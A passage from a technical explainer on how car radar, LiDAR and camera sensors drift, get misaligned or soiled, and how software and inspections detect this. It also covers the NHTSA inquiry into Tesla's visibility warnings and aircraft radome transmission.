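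A sideways error can put another vehicle in the wrong lane. Burza calculates the smallest angle that does so as

α = arctan(W/2r)

where W is the width of the lane and r the distance to the vehicle. For a lane 3.75 metres wide, the angle is 2.1 degrees at 50 metres, 1.1 at 100 and 0.5 at 200. The formula assumes a straight road and a vehicle in the middle of its lane. If the vehicle drives half a metre off-centre, 0.8 degrees is enough at 100 metres.

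Misalignment also matters more at high speed, because radars recognise stationary objects by comparing their measured approach speed with the speed expected from the car's own motion. To a car moving at speed v, a signpost at an angle θ from straight ahead seems to approach at v cos θ. If the car is travelling at 30 metres per second, the signpost is 30 degrees to one side and the radar's aim is off by 2 degrees, the radar measures an approach speed of 26.0 metres per second, but the software calculates that it should be 25.4. It may then classify the signpost as moving at half a metre per second. At a parking speed of 2 metres per second, the difference is under 4 centimetres per second, which is small enough to ignore.

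### Radars that point too high or too low

A car radar covers a wide angle from side to side but only a narrow one up and down, so turning it sideways reduces its range only slightly, while tilting it vertically can reduce it a lot. Burza modelled a radar that detects most vehicles at 80 metres and an adult pedestrian at 35 to 47 metres, depending on which way the person is facing. Tilting the radar vertically by 10 degrees lowered the signal by about 10 dB and cut the pedestrian range to 18 to 27 metres. The fourth-root rule for radar range gives almost the same result, 20 to 26 metres.

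According to the abstract, pedestrian detection drops to a third of the maximum range, but that maximum is the aligned radar's range for vehicles. The tilted radar keeps slightly more than half of its aligned range for pedestrians. Ten degrees is also a severe tilt, more typical of a bent bracket than of gradual wear.

A radar that tilts downwards can detect little beyond a certain distance. If its beam extends 5 degrees above and below the centre and the radar tilts down by 7 degrees, the top of the beam slopes down by 2 degrees. From a height of half a metre, the top of the beam meets the road after 14 metres (0.5/tan 2°). The radar may still detect objects farther away through reflections from the road surface, but these are weaker and give the wrong distance and height.

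If a radar that measures height is tilted upward, it reports objects as lower than they are. With a tilt of 2 degrees, a car 50 metres ahead appears 1.75 metres too low, below the road surface. Burza warns that the system may then treat the car as something it can drive over.

Cars with radars at their front corners have a triangular blind area between the two beams. If the radars are 1.6 metres apart and the inner edge of each beam crosses the car's centre line at 15 degrees, the triangle is 3 metres long. If both radars turn outwards by 5 degrees, it grows to 4.5 metres. A forward radar or camera usually covers this area too.

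### What misalignment does to detection

Systems that combine a camera with a LiDAR often project each LiDAR point into the camera image to identify the object it belongs to. An error in the angle between the two sensors shifts every projected point by the same number of pixels, whatever its distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1-degree error shifts the points by 17.5 pixels. A pedestrian half a metre wide spans 50 pixels at 10 metres, so about a third of the points miss the person. At 50 metres the pedestrian spans 10 pixels, so all the points land on whatever is next to the person in the image.

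An error in the sensor's position matters less than an error in its orientation. If the LiDAR is 2 centimetres from its stored position, its points shift by 2 pixels at 10 metres and 0.4 pixels at 50. *The MODISSA testbed* (Borgmann, Schatz and colleagues, 2021), which describes a research van with several LiDARs and cameras, reports that a measuring tape is usually accurate enough for position. Orientation had to come from a calibration procedure, because a newly assembled system is typically off by a few tenths of a degree.

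When two sensors report different positions for the same object, the system may also count it twice. In Burza's simulations, the risk of splitting one object into two tracks rose exponentially with the angle of misalignment.

How much all this lowers a detection score depends heavily on the scoring rule. Suppose a detector draws a perfect box around a car 1.8 metres wide and 50 metres ahead, but a misalignment of 0.5 degrees moves the box sideways by 0.44 metres. The overlap between the drawn and true boxes, divided by their combined area, is

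(1.8 − 0.44)/(1.8 + 0.44) = 0.61

The KITTI benchmark, a long-established test for driving systems, requires an overlap of 0.7 for cars, so it would count the box as wrong and the car as missed. The newer nuScenes benchmark measures the distance between the centres of the boxes, with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, and would accept the box at every limit. A similar misalignment could therefore greatly reduce a system's score on KITTI but have little effect on its nuScenes score.

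A benchmark may also fail to detect misalignment. Annotators usually draw the true boxes in the LiDAR's own point cloud, so if the LiDAR has turned relative to the car, the boxes have turned with it and the score stays the same. To reveal the problem, researchers have to rotate one sensor's data relative to another's or to the labels. Possenti and colleagues cite a benchmark by Dong and others that includes alignment errors among its 27 artificial corruptions of camera and LiDAR data.

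Possenti and colleagues' fault-injection software shows why data from a misaligned sensor can look normal. At the "severe" setting, rotating a radar scan changed 90 percent of its values, while simulating a dirty cover changed 10 percent. But the rotated scan contained the same echoes, only in the wrong directions. Rotating a LiDAR's point cloud likewise left the number of points and their distances unchanged, so a simple check for missing points would not have detected the fault.

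### How much do LiDARs and radars drift?

The most detailed figures are for spinning LiDARs that are now about a decade old. In the 2016 study *Calibration and Stability Analysis of the VLP-16 Laser Scanner*, Glennie, Kusari and Facchin examined three units of a popular 16-laser model. They left each unit in a freezer at −15 °C overnight, then aimed it at a wall 5 metres away in a warm room until its internal temperature reached 40 °C. No laser's average distance error varied by more than 1.5 cm. In three-hour tests at a constant room temperature, the readings stayed within 2 cm of their average, but those from some lasers kept shifting even after the unit had warmed up.

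Distance readings from an older lidar with 64 lasers shifted by several centimetres in the first 30 to 60 minutes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Characterization of a RS-LiDAR for 3D Perception*, found a smaller effect in a competing 16-laser model. Its measured distance to a wall 1.45 metres away fell by more than 5 mm in 15 minutes, then rose until the 41st minute. The researchers suspected that heat was deforming a mirror, but couldn't read the internal temperature to check.

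Glennie and colleagues also tried to improve the factory calibration. They scanned a room from two places with the LiDAR at different angles, and adjusted each laser's stored direction and distance correction until points from the same wall lay in one plane. This made the point cloud 10 to 20 percent more accurate. But the improvement disappeared when they applied the new values to another set of scans from the same unit, because the calibration had drifted by about as much as they had corrected.

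Such errors matter in surveying but hardly in driving. An error of 2 centimetres in the distance to a vehicle 50 metres ahead doesn't change when to brake. The tests also lasted hours, so they don't show how the internal geometry changes over ten years.

The test bench built by Kettelgerdes and colleagues can reveal drift in the intrinsic calibration of newer LiDARs without a spinning head. It averages several frames to reduce noise, which is useful because the sensors have only one pixel for every 0.9 degrees. A drift of a tenth of a pixel would shift an object's measured position by about 4 centimetres at the sensors' maximum range of 25 metres.

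In 2026 Kettelgerdes, Elger and three co-authors followed this with an analysis of the geometrical stability of solid-state car LiDARs over temperature and lifetime. Possenti and colleagues cite this analysis on calibration drift caused by temperature. Their software simulates thermal drift in a LiDAR as a distance error, set to 10 centimetres at the "severe" setting. This is more than six times the largest temperature-related change that Glennie and colleagues measured, so it may be best to treat that setting as a stress test.

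In radars, heat can affect the measured direction by changing the phase of the signal, the point that the wave has reached in its cycle, from one antenna to the next. With antennas half a wavelength apart,

sin θ = Δφ/180°

where Δφ is the phase difference in degrees. If heat adds 5 degrees between each antenna and the next, an object straight ahead appears 1.6 degrees to one side. At 77 GHz, 5 degrees corresponds to a difference in path length of only 0.05 mm. For research on this drift in car radars, Possenti and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Harter and others of a radar that calibrates itself behind a cover.

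There is less evidence on how often cars on the road have a misaligned sensor. Stowe and colleagues searched repair shops and junkyards and found one slightly misaligned radar, which shows that such cars exist but not how common they are.

### Calibrating a sensor while driving

Online calibration updates the stored calibration values during normal driving. The software generally measures something whose true geometry is known or can be inferred, searches for the sensor angles that best fit the measurement, and combines many such estimates to reduce noise. *SensorX2car* (Yan, Luo and colleagues, 2023) offers free software that does this for cameras, LiDARs and radars within minutes.

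For a radar, Yan and colleagues use the approach speed of stationary objects. If the radar has turned by ψ, an object measured at angle θ approaches at

v_radar = v_car cos(θ + ψ)

The software tries evenly spaced values of ψ and keeps the one that fits the most radar points, on the assumption that most objects are stationary. It then discards the moving objects and fits the cosine curve to the rest. It repeats this for each frame and averages the results. Real radar data was so noisy that the researchers added the car's own position, which lets the software follow one stationary object over several frames.

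This method needs objects at the side of the road. At 20 metres per second, a misalignment of 1 degree changes the expected speed of an object at 45 degrees by 0.25 metres per second. For an object straight ahead, the change is 0.003 metres per second, far too small to measure. A long-range radar with a narrow view is therefore harder to calibrate in this way than a corner radar.

For a camera, a neural network estimates two things in each picture: the slope of the horizon and the position of the vanishing point, where the parallel edges of a straight road seem to meet. The position gives the camera's sideways and up-and-down angles, and the slope gives its roll, the rotation around its line of sight. The software uses a stretch of driving only if the estimates are steady, which usually means that the road is straight and flat. But on a long, even bend, the estimates could be steady and wrong.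 If the bend has a radius of 2,000 metres, the road 50 metres ahead points 1.4 degrees away from the car's heading.

For a LiDAR, the software finds the road surface in the point cloud to get pitch, roll and height. It then compares the direction the LiDAR faces with the direction the car is moving. This comparison also works best on a straight road.

Borgmann and colleagues instead recommend a zigzag drive of no more than 20 seconds through a built-up area. Their method combines all the LiDAR points from the drive into one cloud, using a navigation system to track the van. If the stored angles are wrong, scans from different positions place the same wall in slightly different spots, which blurs the cloud. The software measures the thickness of each small patch of surface and searches for the three angles that make the patches thinnest.

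The van has to zigzag because driving straight does not reveal every angle. On a straight road, a LiDAR that leans to one side produces a leaning but sharp point cloud, so the method detects no error to correct. When the van turns, the lean points in a different direction and the walls no longer line up. For a similar reason, Borgmann and colleagues needed surfaces facing many directions, which are easier to find in towns than in open country.

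This method left an estimated error of less than 0.1 degrees, or 17 centimetres at 100 metres. That is accurate enough to keep a car in the right lane, but a tilt of 0.1 degrees still causes a 3-metre distance error in a camera that relies on the road plane. The van also had a high-grade navigation system with a precision satellite receiver, which few private cars have.

Calibration accuracy is hard to verify on the road because nobody knows a moving car's true sensor angles exactly. Yan and colleagues judged their real-world results partly by whether repeated estimates agreed, a check that would reveal random noise but miss a constant error. For example, if repairs leave the rear wheels slightly out of line, the car's body points slightly away from its direction of travel. Software that assumes the car moves straight forwards would then make the same error on every trip. This may not affect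 collision prediction, which depends on the direction of travel.

### What the sensors cannot reveal about each other

Much calibration research compares one sensor with another, which can be fairly direct for LiDARs whose views overlap. The software in *Online Calibration of Extrinsic Parameters for Solid-State LIDAR Systems* removes stray points, works out which way each small piece of surface faces, describes the shape around each point and matches similar shapes between the LiDARs' point clouds.

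If a camera and a LiDAR share a roof rail and the rail tilts, the LiDAR points still land on the right pixels, but both sensors are misaligned with the car. Only a comparison with the road or the car's motion would reveal the tilt. Tahiraj, Edinger and colleagues (2025), in *CaLiV*, argue that researchers have neglected sensor-to-vehicle calibration, although planning a safe path depends on it.

Tahiraj and colleagues' method can handle LiDARs that never detect the same object at the same time. For example, a car with one LiDAR facing forwards and another facing backwards drives in a curve past a target. The software combines the LiDARs' views, using motion sensors to work out where the car was at each moment, and searches for the mounting angles that make the views agree. Tahiraj and colleagues report accurate results for the LiDARs' positions and angles relative to each other, and for their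 angles relative to the car. But they assume that the motion sensors are already calibrated, so an error in those sensors could affect the result.

A timing error can also look like a misalignment. If a camera's pictures arrive 50 milliseconds late while the car turns at 20 degrees per second, they appear to be rotated by 1 degree. Software that adjusted the camera's angle to compensate would make the error worse when the car next turned the other way.

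### Workshop calibration and the loose bracket

In a workshop, a technician typically parks the car on a level floor and places targets at measured positions in front of it. This doesn't require suitable roads and gives a definite result before the car leaves. Yan and colleagues consider such methods precise enough but slow, and the equipment expensive. The calibration also depends on careful measurement. If a target 4 metres away is 1 centimetre too far to the left, the calibration is off by 0.14 degrees, more than the error Borgmann and colleagues estimated for their van. If the target is 1 centimetre too high or too low, a camera that uses the road plane to estimate distance would be off by about 4.5 metres at 50 metres.

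Online calibration responds more quickly to later changes, but averaging over a long period to remove noise slows the correction. If the average has a time constant of 10 minutes and a knock turns the sensor by 1 degree, the stored value is still wrong by 0.37 degrees 10 minutes later, which is an error of 0.64 metres at a distance of 100 metres. Averaging over a shorter period would correct the error sooner, but misleading bends would also affect the stored value more.

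Online calibration corrects the stored angle but does not physically realign the sensor. A radar that points 10 degrees too low can then report correct directions, but most of its power still goes into the road and it detects pedestrians only at shorter range. Burza therefore recommends correcting a misalignment only within the sensor's working range, and alerting the rest of the system when the misalignment exceeds that range.

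A loose bracket is the hardest case, because online calibration can hide it. If the bracket slips by a tenth of a degree each month, the software corrects each step and the driver notices nothing until the bracket gives way. The sensor may also shake while its average direction stays correct. If it swings by half a degree either way, 20 times a second, an object 50 metres ahead appears to jump by up to 44 centimetres to each side, and averaging over several minutes cannot remove that error.

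Software could make a loose bracket easier to detect by recording its calibration corrections. Corrections for thermal drift should rise and fall with the temperature, and a single knock should appear as one step. A loose bracket is more likely to produce corrections that keep growing or that differ between smooth and rough roads. A technician who sees that pattern has a reason to check the screws before recalibrating, since a new calibration on a loose mount may soon be wrong again.

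## Can a system notice that its own sensors are degrading?

A log of calibration corrections can help reveal a loose bracket, but not a pitted windscreen or a weak laser. A car on the road has no test target in front of it, so its software has to infer such changes. It can monitor signals inside the sensor, assess the quality of the image or point cloud, compare sensors with each other, or compare their output with a map, a known landmark or other cars.

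### Four ways to check a sensor on the road

A LiDAR can use its own laser pulse to check its window, because dirt on the window reflects part of the pulse straight back. If the window is 3 cm from the detector, this reflection arrives 0.2 nanoseconds after the pulse leaves, while an echo from a car 5 metres away takes 33 nanoseconds. An early reflection much stronger than that of a clean window suggests a blockage. Other internal signals can reveal wear. For example, a laser has probably aged if it needs more current than it used to for the same light output at the same temperature. These signals hardly depend on traffic or weather, so they are fairly easy to interpret. But a clear film of water may reflect too little light to stand out, and a camera can't check its window this way because it emits no light.

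Software can also look for signs of degradation in the image or point cloud. For example, it can count the echoes a LiDAR receives from the road surface 20 metres ahead and treat a lasting drop as a sign of lost sensitivity. A wet road also returns fewer echoes, so the software has to distinguish a change in the sensor from a change in the scene. This is easier for dirt than for wear, because a smudge stays in the same part of the picture while the road moves past.

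Comparing sensors removes some of that uncertainty. If a car's radar and camera both used to detect vehicles ahead at about 110 metres, and the camera now detects them only at 90, the camera has probably degraded. But if the two sensors report different positions for the same vehicle, the disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong.

Networks that combine sensors do not necessarily make this comparison. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) tested detectors that merge camera and LiDAR data into one view from above. Removing all the LiDAR data reduced the standard detectors' mAP to zero, although the cameras still worked. Losing the cameras did less harm.

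Zhang and colleagues added a second path that uses only the cameras. During part of the training, they left out the LiDAR data in a quarter of the examples and the camera data in another quarter. The modified detectors reached an mAP of up to 0.347 without LiDAR. A small component uses the LiDAR data to calculate how much weight to give the camera-only path. Zhang and colleagues warn that this weight is not a calibrated estimate of the LiDAR's reliability. Training adjusts it only to improve detection. A network can therefore work around a failed sensor without producing a signal that the car could use to warn its driver.

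A car can check its camera against known landmarks. Suppose the camera used to recognise a certain road sign from 80 metres and now does so only from 65. Fog or a low sun could explain the difference on one morning, but the weather is an unlikely cause if other cars with the same camera model recognised the sign from 80 metres within the same hour. This check requires cars to share data, and it misses any change that affects the whole fleet, such as cameras of the same age all slowly going out of focus.

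### Soiling detection: from tiles to a severity score

Most published work on self-monitoring concerns dirt on cameras. The French supplier Valeo, which also develops cleaning systems, did much of the early work. Its first network, SoilingNet, labelled each image as a whole. Such a label is enough to start a washer, but it doesn't show which parts of the image are still usable. Segmentation shows this by labelling every pixel, but it needs carefully drawn training examples and more computing power. A compromise is to divide the image into tiles and classify each tile as clean, transparent, semi-transparent or opaque.

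Das, Křížek and colleagues (2020), in *TiledSoilingNet*, point out a weakness of choosing one class per tile. If a network scores a tile as 47 percent clean, 5 percent transparent, 13 percent semi-transparent and 35 percent opaque, it labels the tile clean and the washer stays off, although the three dirty classes add up to 53 percent. Their network instead estimates coverage, the share of each tile that each class occupies. This part of the network runs about ten times faster than an equivalent one for segmentation.

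The Valeo team used 105,987 images from the four cameras around a car, with dirty areas outlined roughly by hand. The typical error in coverage was about 10 percentage points for each class. The team also tested the simpler method of one class per tile, with 16 tiles per image:

| True class of the tile | Share classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Clean | 91% |
| Transparent | 58% |
| Semi-transparent | 70% |
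| Opaque | 89% |

With the three dirty classes combined, the network classified fewer than 1 percent of dirty tiles as clean, but it classified 9 percent of clean tiles as dirty. A third of the tiles in this test were dirty, which is probably far more than on an ordinary drive. If only 1 percent of tiles were dirty, about nine in ten warnings would be false at the same error rates. A system can avoid many false warnings by waiting until several tiles have been classified as dirty for several seconds. But some false warnings last that long, because the network often misclassified clouds and sun glare as opaque dirt.

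Some of the errors come from the labels. Das and colleagues report that people struggle to tell transparent from semi-transparent dirt and sometimes label it inconsistently. Results also varied between cameras. The network correctly classified 79 percent of transparent tiles from the right-hand camera but only 24 percent from the left-hand one, where it misclassified 37 percent as opaque.

Lack of variety in the images may be a more serious problem. Random changes to the brightness, colour and orientation of training images usually help a network cope with new scenes, but here they lowered its scores. Das and colleagues suspect that the network was partly memorising a dataset with too few different scenes. If so, its accuracy on unfamiliar roads would be lower than the figures in the table.

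A newer method estimates how serious the dirt is as well as how much of the picture it covers. *A Static-to-Temporal Framework for Interpretable Camera Lens Soiling Severity Estimation* (2026), by researchers at Hunan University and China's National University of Defense Technology, divides the picture into 64 tiles and gives each a severity

s = 0.15 p₁ + 0.50 p₂ + 1.0 p₃

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of the tile with transparent, semi-transparent and opaque dirt. The score for the whole picture is

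S = 0.5 A + 0.4 B + 0.1 C

Here A is the average of s over all tiles, and B is an average weighted towards the centre of the picture. C emphasises the worst tiles, with a reduction of up to 90 percent if their dirt is transparent.

If a transparent film covers the whole picture, A and B are both 0.15, C is 0.015 and S is 0.14. If mud completely covers eight tiles near the centre, which together have a quarter of the weight in B, then A is 0.125, B is 0.25, C is 0.89 and S is 0.25. A score that measured only the dirty area would be eight times as high for the film as for the mud.

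The researchers chose these weights partly by how much each kind of dirt seems to spoil the picture, and they describe the weights as adjustable. The low weight for transparent dirt may not suit pedestrian detection, because in Kim and colleagues' study a single large, transparent water droplet on plain glass hid all of the smallest human figures.

The network learned from 3,200 images in WoodScape, a public dataset from Valeo, with 800 more for validation and 1,000 for testing. The formula also supplied the severity labels for these images, so a good result on them shows that the network can reproduce the formula, but not that the formula is right. A more demanding test used 50,458 frames from hundreds of commercial trucks in normal service, divided into 522 groups of consecutive images, each labelled with a visual severity level from 1 to 5. The network's ranking of the groups had a correlation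 of 0.79 with the labelled levels, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is encouraging for a network trained on a different set of cameras, although only 17 groups had the highest severity. A good ranking also doesn't determine the score at which a car should wash the lens or switch off a function.

Scores from single frames flicker as trees, shadows and other cars pass behind the dirt. To steady them, the system combines each new score Ŝₜ with the previous result:

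Sₜ = (1 − α) Sₜ₋₁ + α Ŝₜ

A small network chooses α for each frame, between 0.05 and 0.40. Lower values make the result steadier but slower to respond. The method reduced the flicker by 51.5 percent. With α at 0.25, about the average in the truck test, the result covers 90 percent of a sudden change in eight frames, or roughly a quarter of a second at 30 frames per second. With α at 0.05, it needs 45 frames, or 1.5 seconds.

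Real video of lenses getting dirty is scarce, so the researchers trained this part on 482 artificial sequences of 32 frames. In each one, a fixed layer of dirt covers a moving scene, so none shows a lens being splashed or washed. They tested how the method responds to change mainly by inserting a few frames from another recording. The method works over a span of seconds, so it can stop a warning from flickering but can't show that a lens has become worse since last year.

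### Does 99 percent accuracy on LiDAR windows carry over to the road?

Public data on dirty LiDAR windows are harder to find, so Wei, Quo and colleagues (2025) made their own dataset for *LiDAR Contamination Recognition Based on Optimized PointNet*. They simulated mud and leaves on a LiDAR, recorded data on city roads, and labelled the data as clean, muddy or covered by leaves. They then trained a version of PointNet, a neural network that processes point clouds directly, on the position and strength of each echo. The network classified more than 99 percent of the test data correctly.

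That result shows that mud and leaves produce recognisable patterns in a point cloud, even in traffic. It probably overstates how well the network would work on other cars. Dried salt, dew and a thin layer of dust fit none of the three classes, but the network still assigns them to one. The nearly clear covers from the Audi test car showed that light contamination can matter too.

The number of independent patches of dirt matters more than the number of frames. A LiDAR that scans ten times a second records 6,000 nearly identical views of the same lump of mud in ten minutes. If those frames are split between the training and test sets, the network can score well by recognising that particular lump. Even if the network recognised all ten patches in a test set of ten independent patches, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its failure rate for new patches would be 26 percent (1 − 0.05^(1/10)).

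Even a real accuracy of 99 percent may be too low for a warning based on single scans. A network that wrongly reports dirt in 1 percent of clean scans produces 360 false reports an hour. Requiring several reports in a row would remove most of them if the errors were independent, but a long tunnel or an empty field could cause the same error in hundreds of consecutive scans. A stronger test would use naturally dirty windows and keep whole routes, days and LiDAR units out of the training data. Wei and colleagues intend their work as a basis for automatic cleaning, where a false alarm mainly wastes washer fluid, but switching off emergency braking would require more certainty.

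### How a moving baseline hides slow change

A month's wear changes a sensor's readings less than normal variation in light, temperature and weather does, so software has to add up small differences over many measurements to detect it.

A standard method is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Let x₀ be the normal reading, or baseline, and xₜ the reading at time t. To detect a fall, the test calculates

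Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + (x₀ − xₜ) − k)

and raises an alarm when Cₜ exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k is a small amount subtracted each time, so that random variation around the normal value doesn't build up. The total can't go below zero, so a long good period doesn't delay the detection of a later fall.

Suppose a camera has a sharpness of 100 when new and loses half a point every month. Let k be 1 and h be 8, and leave out random variation for now. The table compares a fixed baseline of 100 with a baseline that is reset each month to the average of the previous three readings.

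| Month | Reading | Fall from fixed baseline | Total C, fixed | Fall from moving baseline | Total C, moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 99.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 98.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 98.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 6 | 97.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 7 | 96.5 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 8 | 96.0 | 4.0 | 10.5 (alarm) | 1.0 | 0 |

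With the fixed baseline, the alarm comes in month 8, after sharpness has fallen only 4 points. The moving baseline never triggers an alarm, even though sharpness falls to 70 over five years, because each reading is only 1 point below the average of the previous three and the allowance cancels that point.

The same thing happens after a small sudden change. If the sharpness drops by 2 points and stays there, the fixed-baseline total grows by 1 a month and passes 8 in the ninth month. The moving-baseline total peaks at 1.3 and returns to zero by the fourth month, because the baseline has fallen to the lower reading.

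Updating the baseline lets a car adapt to a new climate and avoids repeated warnings about a harmless difference. A slower update can keep some of these benefits. In this example, comparing each month with the same month a year earlier would show a steady fall of 6 points and remove most seasonal effects, although the car would have no baseline for its first year. In general, the test gives no warning if the monthly loss multiplied by the baseline's average age in months is no more than k.

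Someone has to record a fixed baseline for each car when the sensor is new and clean, and record a new one when a workshop replaces the sensor or windscreen. If the workshop resets the baseline at every service, it becomes a moving baseline that treats each year's wear as normal.

### False alarms and delay

Real readings vary, and an occasional run of bad ones will trigger an alarm in a healthy sensor. Raising the threshold makes this rarer but delays the detection of a real fault. If the monthly readings vary independently along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, and k is still 1, a standard approximation gives these averages for the fixed-baseline test:

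| Threshold h | Months between false alarms in one healthy car | Months to detect a lasting fall of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 119 | 6.4 |
| 8 | 338 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 938 | 10.3 |

Each increase of 2 in the threshold adds about two months of delay and cuts the false alarm rate by nearly two-thirds. At a threshold of 8, a healthy car would have a false alarm about once in 28 years. An owner might find that acceptable, but a manufacturer with a million cars would have about 3,000 false alarms a month.

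Readings in real cars are not independent, which makes matters worse. A wet winter can lower the sharpness for three months in a row in every car in a region. Correcting for temperature and weather helps, and so does comparing the car with others nearby.

The right balance depends on how quickly the problem develops and what the car does in response. A delay of eight months may be acceptable for a slow loss of focus if the remedy is a workshop visit, but the car has to react to mud on a camera within a second or so. In vehicle tests by Stowe and colleagues, one car displayed a radar fault only after about 15 minutes.

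### Sharpness is not the same as detection

A CUSUM test on sharpness can miss the changes that matter for safety even when it works correctly. If a droplet removes all detail from 1 percent of the picture, the average sharpness falls by about 1 percent, which is easily lost in normal variation. But the droplet can completely hide a pedestrian 60 metres away, who is only about 28 pixels tall at a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A thin, even haze might lower the contrast of the whole picture by 20 percent without hiding any nearby car from the detector. A single limit on image quality would then trigger an alarm for the haze but not for the droplet.

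The network's confidence may stay high when the camera is misaligned, so it is not a reliable substitute. A more direct measure is the distance at which the system first detects an object. When a car recognises a parked lorry 40 metres ahead, the software can search earlier frames, using the car's movement to work out where the lorry should have appeared at 60 and 80 metres. A fall in the average first-detection distance over thousands of objects would show a loss of detection, and a CUSUM test could track it. This method misses objects that the system never detects, because there is no detection to trace back from, but a second sensor or a map can supply some of those cases.

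### The investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

The clearest public case of whether a system recognises poor input in time involves glare, fog and airborne dust rather than ageing. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver assistance system that relies on cameras. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced software meant to detect when conditions degrade the cameras' view and to warn the driver.

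NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles on 17 October 2024. Its opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), described the problem as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles. The new summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), defines the problem more narrowly, as a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. It lists nine crashes, one fatal, and six more recent incidents that might be related.

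In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 64 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If the driver takes two seconds to react, the car covers another 60 metres first. To be useful, a warning about a stopped vehicle ahead therefore has to come when the car is at least 124 metres away, or about four seconds before it would reach the vehicle.

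Tesla began work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted a report on the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting, so there may have been more than nine crashes.

NHTSA's questions to Tesla cover many of the quantities an outsider would need to judge such a system. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026) asked how much time passes between the first appearance of an obstruction such as fog and its detection, and between detection and the warning. It asked for the numbers of correct, false and missed detections, the thresholds, and the number of training examples that show fog, glare or airborne dust. It also asked which conditions the system cannot recognise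 at all.

NHTSA asked Tesla what it has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused the system to miss more real cases. It also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removed its chime. The warning's design matters because even a prompt detection is of little use if the driver doesn't notice the warning.

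Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including those about the individual crashes and the measures against false detections. The agency must conduct an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*). In early December 2026, the investigation still appeared to be open and had not led to a recall.

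## What is different for aircraft?

An airline can remove an aircraft's nose cover and measure on a test range how much of the radar signal it lets through, whereas car software has to infer wear in a sensor cover from the traffic and signs it detects. Aviation has used such measurements for decades, but only for weather radar. Cameras that help an aircraft land are newer, and their maintenance practices are less established.

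### What a sensor meets in flight

Much of the extra wear comes from speed. At 250 knots (129 metres per second), a common speed limit at low altitude, a raindrop or grain of sand hits the nose with about 18 times the energy it would have at 30 metres per second. Aviation Consumer's *Radome Repairs* lists rain, sand, grit and hail among the causes of wear, along with exhaust or propeller wash from other aircraft, which sandblasts aircraft that queue too closely for take-off.

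Every flight is also a pressure and temperature cycle. Between sea level and 11 kilometres, the outside pressure falls by more than three-quarters and the temperature typically drops by about 70 degrees. Air leaks out of small cavities during the climb, and damp air enters during the descent. Aviation Consumer describes how the moisture then freezes and thaws, which widens the cracks that let it in. A short-haul aircraft making six flights a day goes through about 2,000 cycles a year. One swing of 70 degrees does as much damage as four swings of 40 under the Coffin–Manson model, with the exponent of 2.5 used earlier for car cameras. Heated windows and short cruises would reduce the damage.

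Insects live mostly near the ground, so an aircraft collects them during take-off and may still carry their dried remains when it uses its camera to land. De-icing fluid is thickened to cling to the aircraft until the take-off run, and it could leave a film on a camera window. Measurements of how either affects a landing camera are hard to find. Ice is better documented because aviation rules already deal with it.

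Flying through rain, snow or dust also builds up static electricity on the nose. According to Aviation Week's *Know Your Radome, An Important Structure, Part 2*, designers use anti-static coatings and metal strips to conduct the charge to the airframe. The strips also protect against lightning.

An airframe bends in flight, so a camera calibrated on the ground may point in a slightly different direction in the air. If one end of a half-metre mount moves by 1 mm relative to the other, the camera turns by 0.11 degrees. Wings bend much more than the nose, and both are possible camera positions in *LARD* (2023), which introduced a public dataset of runway images.

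### How a radome loses transmission

An aircraft's radome must withstand the airflow and let radio waves through. Many airliner radomes have two thin skins with a honeycomb core between them. As with a car radar's cover, an extra layer of paint or a patch of the wrong thickness can increase reflections.

*Maintenance of Weather Radar Radomes* (1977), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes holes burnt by static discharge as probably the most frequent damage to radomes. Some are almost too small to see. Water that enters through a hole separates the radome's skin from its core and does more damage if it freezes. Enough water weakens the radar signal and distorts the beam. This can look like a fault in the radar, so a mechanic might replace a working radar and leave the wet radome in place.

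The circular lists 20 kinds of improper repair, including oversized patches, metallic paint, honeycomb cells filled with resin, and repairs made without first drying the wall. The trade association AEA warns that dent filler and even thin stripes of metallic paint interfere with the signal. Body filler and metallic paint on car bumpers cause similar problems.

### Transmission as a number

To measure transmission, a technician sends a signal to the radar antenna with and without the radome in place. If the antenna receives 10 microwatts without the radome and 8.4 with it, the transmission efficiency is 84 percent. The technician takes measurements across the radome's "window", the area that the radar beam passes through as it scans, and averages the results.

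Tripp's *Radomes* (2001) gives five classes based on that average. The last two columns below follow from the radar equation. A storm usually fills the radar's beam, so its echo weakens with the square of the distance. The range is therefore proportional to transmission, rather than to the square root of transmission as it is for a car.

| Class | Average one-way transmission | Echo left after two passes | Storm range compared with class A |
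|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 81% | 100% |
| B | 87% | 76% | 97% |
| C | 84% | 71% | 93% |
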